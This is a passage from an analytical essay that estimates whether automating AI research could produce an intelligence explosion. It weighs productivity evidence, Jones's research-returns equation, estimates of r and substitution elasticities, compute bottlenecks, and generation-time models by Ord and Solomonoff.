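Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Wordy code probably explains some of the drop at the top of the table, but it can't explain the drop from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute that second drop to the human work at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. On their figures, if the human effort at a stage stayed the same, even an unlimited supply from the previous stage would multiply that stage's output by only about 1.6.

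They call the model behind this estimate highly stylised, and they fitted it to autocomplete alone, which only helps with writing code. Agents raised the output of the middle stages much more than the model predicts, presumably because they also do some of the work there. As the tools improve, the bottleneck therefore seems to be moving closer to the finished product, which the critics of Amdahl's law would expect.

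The release figures may understate AI's effect if each release now contains more improvements than it used to. They may also overstate it, because developers often adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy anyway. Commits also rose by 23% after developers adopted Docker, a popular tool that has nothing to do with AI.

The gain from faster work can shrink further after a product is released. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow. This may matter less for research, because an AI company doesn't have to win customers for each experiment. But the company could easily run three times as many experiments and find few extra methods worth keeping.

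### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Researchers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them can be unreliable, though they would be much simpler to collect. Just after finishing the work, developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Even people who remember their work accurately can overestimate how much AI speeds up their research, because AI changes which tasks they take on. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of her week on her usual work without AI, and 10 hours using AI to build charts and dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. She would be right that her week's output would have taken 130 hours without AI, which makes her 3.25 times as fast. But if the charts and dashboards are worth only as much to her project as 15 hours of her usual work,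 she has produced 45 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, a gain of about 13%.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed of their work and, separately, its value. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR suspects that even the figures for value are too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the results of its trials, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

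In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. The question asked only about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should reduce overcounting from work done only because AI made it easy, but Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Anthropic also gives an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but probably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

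Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software without AI, so the results don't rely on memory. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, a contributor's output would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours to reproduce. The estimates measure the labour that AI saved, but not whether the work was worth doing.

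There is no reliable way to correct for all this. Subtracting 40 points from every estimate would treat 2026 models like those of early 2025. Self-reports are useful mainly for showing that the gain is growing, and perhaps for setting a rough upper limit on its size.

### From eight times the code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa starts from this figure and tries to work out the actual gain.

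He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. If σ is 1, the researcher's speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The answer hardly changes for other plausible values of σ, even though σ mattered a lot earlier. Kwa starts from the amount of code, which depends on both how fast people write it and how much time they spend on it. If σ is 0.5, people shift their time away from coding, so AI must make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and the overall speed-up is 2.75. If σ is 2, they spend most of their time coding, so a coding speed-up of 4.8 is enough, and the overall speed-up is 2.9.

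This assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time. If the other half of their work were a strict bottleneck, they would have no use for more than twice as much code, however quickly they could write it. If they write eight times as much, either code can replace some of the other work or much of the new code achieves little. Kwa leans towards the first explanation. Demirer and colleagues' estimated elasticity of 0.25 points to the second, although it describes the stages of software production and not a researcher's time. With that elasticity, Kwa's formulas give eight times as much code only if coding is about 270 times faster, which is hard to believe.

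Kwa also adjusts for code quality. If AI helps much more with unimportant code than with important code, his range falls to 2.3–2.7. Code written with AI may also be longer for the same function. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. Applying that factor as well lowers the range to 1.8–2.1. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

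His central estimate is that researchers at Anthropic were about 2.5 times as fast. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His figure for the share of time spent coding is only a rough median of what people told him.

Faster researchers don't speed up the whole research programme by the same factor, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, if compute stays the same, the pace of research is proportional to the researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. Under this rule, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for researchers gives about 1.7 for research. This agrees with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

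### How much of the speed-up survives

When coding speeds up, research speeds up much less. Kwa's central estimate is that eight times as much code makes research about 1.7 times as fast. The developers on GitHub made 2.8 times as many commits but only 1.3 times as many releases, so releases grew about a sixth as much as commits. Neither figure measures research progress directly, but together they suggest that the AI tools of the first half of 2026 made research at a leading AI company between 1.3 and 1.8 times as fast. Newer models have probably raised that.

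This is a real acceleration, but a tenfold speedup is much further away than the speed of AI coding suggests. If Greenblatt's rule held that far, research on a fixed stock of chips would go ten times as fast only once the researchers themselves were about 66 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the work AI can't speed up, including deciding what to work on, could then take no more than about 1.5% of the time research used to take, or about 36 minutes of a 40-hour week.

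## Whether new ideas become harder to find faster than AI labour grows

AI could make research ten times as fast without setting off a lasting acceleration, because progress will slow again if each improvement takes much more work to find than the one before. The third step in the chain is that AI labour grows quickly enough to prevent this slowdown.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation that Cunningham and colleagues, among others, now apply to AI. Its central equation is

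dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency improves.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. But teams often pursue the same idea, and some work can't start until other work is finished, so λ is probably below 1. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and ten times as many make it about four times as fast.

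The exponent β (beta, unrelated to the β in METR's and Kwa's formulas) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the proportional growth rate, g, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0, a team of constant size can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the rate of improvement falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles, and if β is 1, the rate halves.

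A company that relies on human researchers therefore has to keep hiring just to hold its pace. Once AI does all the research, more efficient algorithms supply the extra staff. With a fixed stock of compute, K, AI labour is K × A. Putting this in place of L gives

g = c × (K × A)^λ × A^(−β) = c × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

Because c and K are constant, the change in the growth rate depends only on λ − β. When A doubles, the additional AI labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

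The table compares two cases, supposing that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months in both.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Change in growth rate per doubling of A | up 7% | down 10% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 15.3 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 8.3 years |

Progress in the first case accelerates, but so slowly that it hardly counts as an explosion. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A^0.1 must reach 10, so efficiency would have to improve ten-billion-fold. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly this happens.

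Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suppose that full automation cuts the first doubling of AI software to one month. With r at 0.7 (and λ at 1), each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. With r at 3, the first five doublings take roughly 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

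In Jones's equation, any r that stays above 1 takes A to infinity on a finite date. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is harder to achieve than such models suggest, because the time each loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If the growth rate rose by ten percentage points every year, progress would keep speeding up, but efficiency would always be finite.

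The letter r means different things in different papers. Cunningham and colleagues use capital R for research effort, Bostrom uses it for the difficulty of improvement, and much of economics uses lowercase r for an interest rate. Even when two papers both use r for the returns to research, one may count only labour while the other also counts spending on equipment, which gives a higher value.

### How ideas got harder in other industries

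There is a simple way to estimate r when progress is steady. A constant growth rate means that the growth in research labour just offsets the rising difficulty of ideas, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

For example, if efficiency doubles three times while the research workforce doubles twice, r is 1.5. This matches the definition of r as the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, since under full automation AI labour grows at the same rate as efficiency.

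Ideas do get harder to find, as Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists documented in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research to sustain the same rate of progress. In Jones's equation, β is above 0 in these fields, but that doesn't show that r is below 1.

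Computer chips are the clearest example. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in research effort from 1971 to 2014, which is just over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times. On these figures, r is about 5. So progress far outpaced the growth in research effort, even in the case used as evidence that ideas got much harder to find.

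The Forethought report gives similar estimates of r, about 7 for computer hardware historically and 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Eth and Davidson think both may be somewhat too high. Both estimates measure research effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as labour. Such a high r never caused a runaway process because chips didn't do the research on better chips.

For the economy as a whole, by contrast, the same calculation gives an r below 1, because income per person has grown more slowly than research effort. AI software could resemble either case, so it makes sense to look at its own history.

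### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several kinds of software. All but the last come from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
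| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is a crude estimate, which comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the first five, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Post-training and other techniques that multiply the gains from better training algorithms might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again. This gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. But the estimates come from years when researchers had more and more chips, so they reduce the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements. The last one matters most, because halving r would by itself lower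 the estimate for image recognition from 1.4 to 0.7, below the threshold of 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1. This lends some support to the case for an explosion, because language models are the closest of the three to the systems that would do the research. But all three estimates use the same method, so a flaw in it could affect them all.

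Cunningham and colleagues instead divide growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in all the research inputs that AI companies use, including staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They assume that efficiency and total inputs both triple each year, which gives a return of exactly 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth vary so much that they could support almost any conclusion. The table keeps the assumption that inputs triple and changes only the estimate of efficiency growth.

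| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 |

These are the returns when every input increases together. If AI labour grew while the stock of chips stayed fixed, returns would be lower, by an amount that depends on how much the need to run experiments limits research.

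An explosion could still happen by other routes if r for software were somewhat below 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines software with research in other sectors and with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors produces a singularity within six years. That scenario requires more than better software, and the result depends on uncertain estimates of AI progress.

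### What the data can't separate

The history of modern AI is short, and for much of it research effort and efficiency both grew fairly steadily. Two steady growth rates are enough to calculate r but not to estimate λ and β separately. That requires periods when research effort grew unusually fast or slowly, so that researchers can see how efficiency growth responded.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken at face value, this λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work would make it less than twice as fast. Researchers may sometimes help each other that much, but it is more likely that some of the progress attributed to them came partly from something else that grew at the same time, such as compute.

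Measures of research effort are also rough. Ho and Whitfill count the authors who published papers in a field, but language models have benefited from ideas from other fields. Suppose efficiency and the number of authors in the field both double every year, which gives r = 1. If half of the useful work came from a neighbouring field where the workforce doubled only every two years, total effort would grow by about 0.75 doublings a year, and r would be about 1.3. If the neighbouring field grew faster instead, r would be lower. Counts of staff at AI companies similarly include people who don't do research and leave out the academics whose ideas the companies use.

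It is also unclear which kind of efficiency to measure. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a model, but existing estimates of r use the cost of training one, and the two costs may fall at different rates. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains part of the drop.

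Some apparent gains in algorithms may depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model, in which C is capability and T is training compute:

C = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose algorithm quality (A) and compute (T) are both 10, so capability (C) is 100. Better algorithms that raise A to 1,000 leave C at 100, because T is still the smaller number. If the company then increases its compute to 100, C rises to 10,000. Algorithmic efficiency is usually estimated by dividing capability by compute, which gives 10 before the compute increase and 100 after it. This would suggest a tenfold gain from algorithms, although the better algorithms would have produced no gain on a fixed stock of chips.

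Real algorithms are less extreme, but the problem still arises. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training uses a lot of compute than when it uses little. This is one reason to expect a lower r when the stock of chips is fixed.

Better data raise a similar difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues cite researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. A company that improves its model by filtering its pre-training text more carefully may get that gain only once, but if the improvement comes from better post-training exercises, AI systems might be able to make many more of them. An estimate of r that combines both kinds of improvement gives little idea of how long the gains will last once AI does the work.

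Some errors make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that surround a model. They also treat more capable AI researchers as if they were just more numerous. If talent matters more than numbers, gains in capability will add more to AI labour than the simple formula implies.

Jones's equation may not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it mostly against growth of a few percent a year, but the number of AI researchers could multiply many times within months. With λ fixed, the equation implies that an unlimited supply of researchers could make unlimited progress in an afternoon. But some problems have to be solved in order, so λ should fall when the workforce grows very quickly.

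### How long a tenfold acceleration would take

Chan and colleagues use the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. These differ by 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace, all 8.5 take about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

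This result depends on more than r. In the table below, r stays at about 1.39 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, but λ takes lower values.

| λ | β | Time to a tenfold pace | Gain in efficiency needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 37 months | nearly 1,000,000-fold |

The gains in the last column may be the more serious problem. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, a larger gain than 370-fold, but compute was growing during that time. A millionfold gain on a fixed stock of chips has no precedent. At some point r must fall below 1, because there is a limit to how much any chip can do, though nobody knows where that limit is. Eth and Davidson expect large gains to be possible before it is reached, since training an AI system that can do research will probably take far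 more computation than a human brain uses while growing up.

Gains could also run out in one part of the work before the others. If a program already uses its chips at half their maximum speed, further research on chip use can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt" that ends once the parts AI helps less with make up most of the cost.

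The estimate also depends on the starting pace. The slower GPT-2 trend implies a doubling time of about nine months, which would lengthen the estimate from 17 months to almost three years. Chan and colleagues start from the current pace, but full automation might immediately raise it. If the first doubling took one month, a tenfold increase from that faster pace would take about four months. Two of the three 90% intervals also allow r to be below 1, in which case progress would never accelerate.

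### Why Naam finds the loop too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical. He calculates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He links his chart of the loop's strength to a model from the Elasticity Institute. This is apparently the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who all belong to the institute.

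Their own rough calculation also finds the loop too weak, but by much less. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from algorithmic efficiency) > 1

They put the first factor at 1 and measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate the third factor at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. The loop then breaks even if each point raises research effort by about 15%.

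Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The feedback loop would then have about 60% of the strength needed for an intelligence explosion.

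Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The evidence on developers' output and Kwa's estimate suggest that AI has made research as a whole perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. If we use that range instead of four, each point adds only 1.6% to 3.7%, and the loop is about 4 to 9 times too weak. Naam may have reached his figure differently, but this change alone is enough to explain most of the gap between the two results.

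Changing the first factor can reverse the conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year and the reported fourfold productivity gain is right, the loop's strength is about 1.2 and it can already sustain itself. That combination is generous, but it shows how little the calculation can be relied on. Two of the people who made the calculation, writing for METR, call it "very loose" and a first draft.

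Naam's result and the estimates of r above 1 also describe different stages of automation. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues measures the loop while people still do much of the research. An r of 1.4 describes what would happen if AI did all of it. Suppose that doubling AI labour today raises total research effort by only about 7%, because people and experiments contribute most of the rest. In the notation of elasticities, research effort responds to AI labour with an exponent of about 0.1, and the strength of the loop is

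1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14

This loop would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself, a factor within Naam's range. If the exponent rose to 1 and r stayed the same, the loop's strength would be 1.4 and progress would accelerate.

Naam is therefore probably right that the loop is too weak now, but his figure can't show what happens after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues expect the exponent to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the exponent would have to exceed about 0.71 if r is 1.4, or about 0.83 if r is 1.2. Better AI researchers can raise it only so far if a shortage of chips holds up their experiments.

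## Whether computing power and waiting time limit the speed-up

Once AI systems can do research, a company may have far more researchers than it can keep busy. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, per day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a day, so the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the few thousand that leading AI companies now employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and expert-level AI might cost more to run than today's models.

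All those AI researchers would need chips for their experiments and would have to wait for training runs to finish. The fourth step in the chain is that neither constraint stops the acceleration.

### How far labour can replace compute

Extra labour can make up for some missing compute. Researchers who are short of chips can think longer about which experiment to run, design a smaller one, or go back over old results. The elasticity of substitution, σ, used earlier to describe how far code can replace other research work, also measures how far labour can replace compute. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises the cost of a given amount of research will increase its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

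If labour (L) and compute for experiments (K) have equal weight, the standard formula is

research effort = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose both inputs start at 1, and then AI multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. At σ = 0.5 the exponent inside the brackets is −1, so research effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. The table gives the results for other values.

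| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | No ceiling |
| 1 (the "Cobb-Douglas" case) | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but that ceiling may be high. At σ = 0.8, raising research effort tenfold would take about 4,100 times the labour, roughly the increase from a few thousand researchers to 20 million. Compute could therefore be a bottleneck that rules out endless acceleration and still allow years of progress to fit into months.

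### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a software intelligence explosion requires in each case, once AI can fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. In terms of r, the returns to research effort, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1.
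- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves.

They consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. At that value, a software intelligence explosion looks possible.

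But researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, because results from much smaller ones may not carry over. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

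An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of computation halves while wages stay the same, and the company's largest training run grows sixfold. The company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. If the input is measured in raw compute, a sixfold rise in use per researcher after a halving in price gives an elasticity of about 2.58. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, the elasticity is zero, because each experiment needs six times as much compute and so costs three times as much, yet the company runs as many per researcher as before.

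Better algorithms don't remove the limit on computing power if experiments have to keep up with the largest models. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten near-frontier experiments a year, and then doubles its algorithmic efficiency. It could now run twenty experiments a year at the old level of capability. But the same efficiency gain makes its leading model more capable, and the company can still run only ten experiments a year at the new level.

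Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited earlier, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year, implies that research compute was nine times training compute. The exact ratio matters little if it was constant. But if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

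They offer one argument for the second version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the extra variable was already part of the quantity they were trying to explain.

The first estimate is also less stable than the second. It drops to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, just below the threshold, if Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The second estimate never rises above 0.13 in any of their checks. Whitfill and Wu both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

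### Correcting the returns to research for compute

Anson Ho and Whitfill assume the middle case, σ = 1, to estimate how a fixed stock of chips would change their own estimates of r. For this they need to know how much labour and compute each contribute to research effort. If a company divides its budget to get the most research effort, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% increase in that input.

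OpenAI's budget for 2024 included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. Counting only research staff, adding their shares in the company and using a broader measure of research spending raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the average, 67%. On that figure, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 26%, and the condition for an explosion becomes

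r × 1/3 > 1

The central estimates of r, which ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, fall to between 0.4 and 0.63. The upper ends of the 90% intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning also fall below 1, and only the one for language models stays above it, at 1.07.

This correction is harsher than Eth and Davidson's halving, but it isn't far from what some believers in a fast explosion assume. The well-known scenario *AI 2027* imagines AI systems that do the work of about 8 million people and speed up AI research about 25-fold, according to a reader's reply to *State of play of AI progress*, an Interconnects essay that criticises the scenario. For a company with 4,000 researchers, that would be 2,000 times as much labour for 25 times the pace. Each doubling of labour would speed up research by about a third, compared with about a quarter under Ho and Whitfill's correction (if research speeds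 up in proportion to effort).

A corrected r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, but automation could still speed up progress a great deal if the company keeps buying chips. Suppose r is 1.2 before the correction, and chips and human staff both triple every year. Algorithmic efficiency then grows about 3.7-fold per year. If AI takes over the research and the chip supply keeps tripling every year, the same equations give growth that settles at ninefold per year.

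The correction also assumes that σ is exactly 1, which keeps labour's share constant. In the earlier example with equal weights and 100 times the labour, labour's share of research effort would rise from 50% to 91% at σ = 2, and most of the correction would disappear. At σ = 0.5 the share would fall to 1%, and dividing r by three would still leave it far too high.

### Whether small experiments can predict large ones

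The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers may not need large experiments. They already train series of small models, plot how the error falls as compute increases and extend the curve to predict how a larger model will perform. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small scales, and think further research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. A company with millions of AI researchers would have plenty of labour for that research.

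If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-sized one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. That gain could be enormous, but it would happen only once. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ratio doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, since the number of useful experiments would still stop growing. To keep avoiding the bottleneck, researchers would have to learn as much from experiments at a ten-thousandth of full size, then at a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

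Small experiments can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Suppose one method saves 20% of the compute at every size, while another saves nothing in a small model and half the compute in the largest. A researcher who tests both only in small models will choose the first. The transformer shows that this worry is realistic. Testing each method at several sizes would help, as long as the trend is visible before the experiments need a lot of compute.

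AI researchers could also save compute by finding bugs before an experiment starts or working out improvements that need no experiment. But they still sometimes waste it, as with the nearly identical training runs in Epoch AI's test.

Interconnects argued the opposite in 2025, that progress has followed compute too closely for better software alone to cause a take-off. The essay also doubts that companies so short of chips would give AI researchers free rein over billions of dollars' worth of them. At least one company has since moved in that direction. As Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so the growth figure doesn't show how large it is now. But chips running those systems can't be used for experiments, so OpenAI evidently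 thinks the extra labour is worth having.

Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much progress comes from better data. But testing a method at the largest scale requires as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

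Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Suppose a manager answers 1.3 times, 1.3 times and 2 times. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the product of the first two answers should equal the third. Here the product is only 1.69, so each input is worth more when the other grows too, which suggests that σ is below 1. If the product were larger than the third answer, σ would be above 1. Managers may misjudge this as badly as developers misjudge their own speed, but they can see which projects are delayed by a shortage of chips.

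### Why the length of each cycle matters

Even with unlimited chips, an AI company would have to wait for an improvement to pre-training to help with further research, because someone must first train a model with it. Jones's equation leaves out this delay, since it treats efficiency as rising continuously, with every small gain taking effect immediately.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out what happens when improvement comes in separate rounds. He calls the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round. Capability can reach infinity on a finite date only if two conditions both hold:

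- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any fixed limit.

Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite after a finite number of rounds. Reaching infinite capability in a finite time would therefore take infinitely many rounds, which is possible only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. Capability would also have to grow without limit over those rounds.

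An endless series of rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds get shorter fast enough. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite. But if the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total eventually passes any number of years, so only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date.

The size of the gains has surprisingly little effect on whether progress reaches a vertical asymptote, the point at which a curve shoots up to infinity. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes time 1/n and multiplies capability A by 2^A, yet progress never reaches an asymptote. In another, the nth round takes time 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to capability, yet progress does reach one. A company that observes r above 1 today therefore can't conclude that its progress is heading for an asymptote.

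Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Phil Trammell, adds a limit to the usual model, which is that some research has to happen in order. In Trammell's approach, the progress researchers can make at one time depends on how good the software already is, so a sudden hundredfold increase in labour may produce a much smaller jump. An explosion then also depends on how easily researchers can divide the work and combine the results.

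### Solomonoff's example with a minimum waiting time

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985, which Ord uses to illustrate the theorem. Suppose computer speeds double every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work that makes this happen. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

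2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year, speed is infinite. This ignores the rising difficulty of research and the time it takes to make chips, but it shows clearly what a minimum generation time does.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes three months.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | Original pace |
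|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 32 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | – | 512 times | 5.7 times |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 times | 8 times |

With the minimum in place, speed doubles at regular intervals from then on, so growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. But each year now contains four doublings, which would have taken eight years at the original pace, so there is still an intelligence explosion in the sense that years of progress fit into months.

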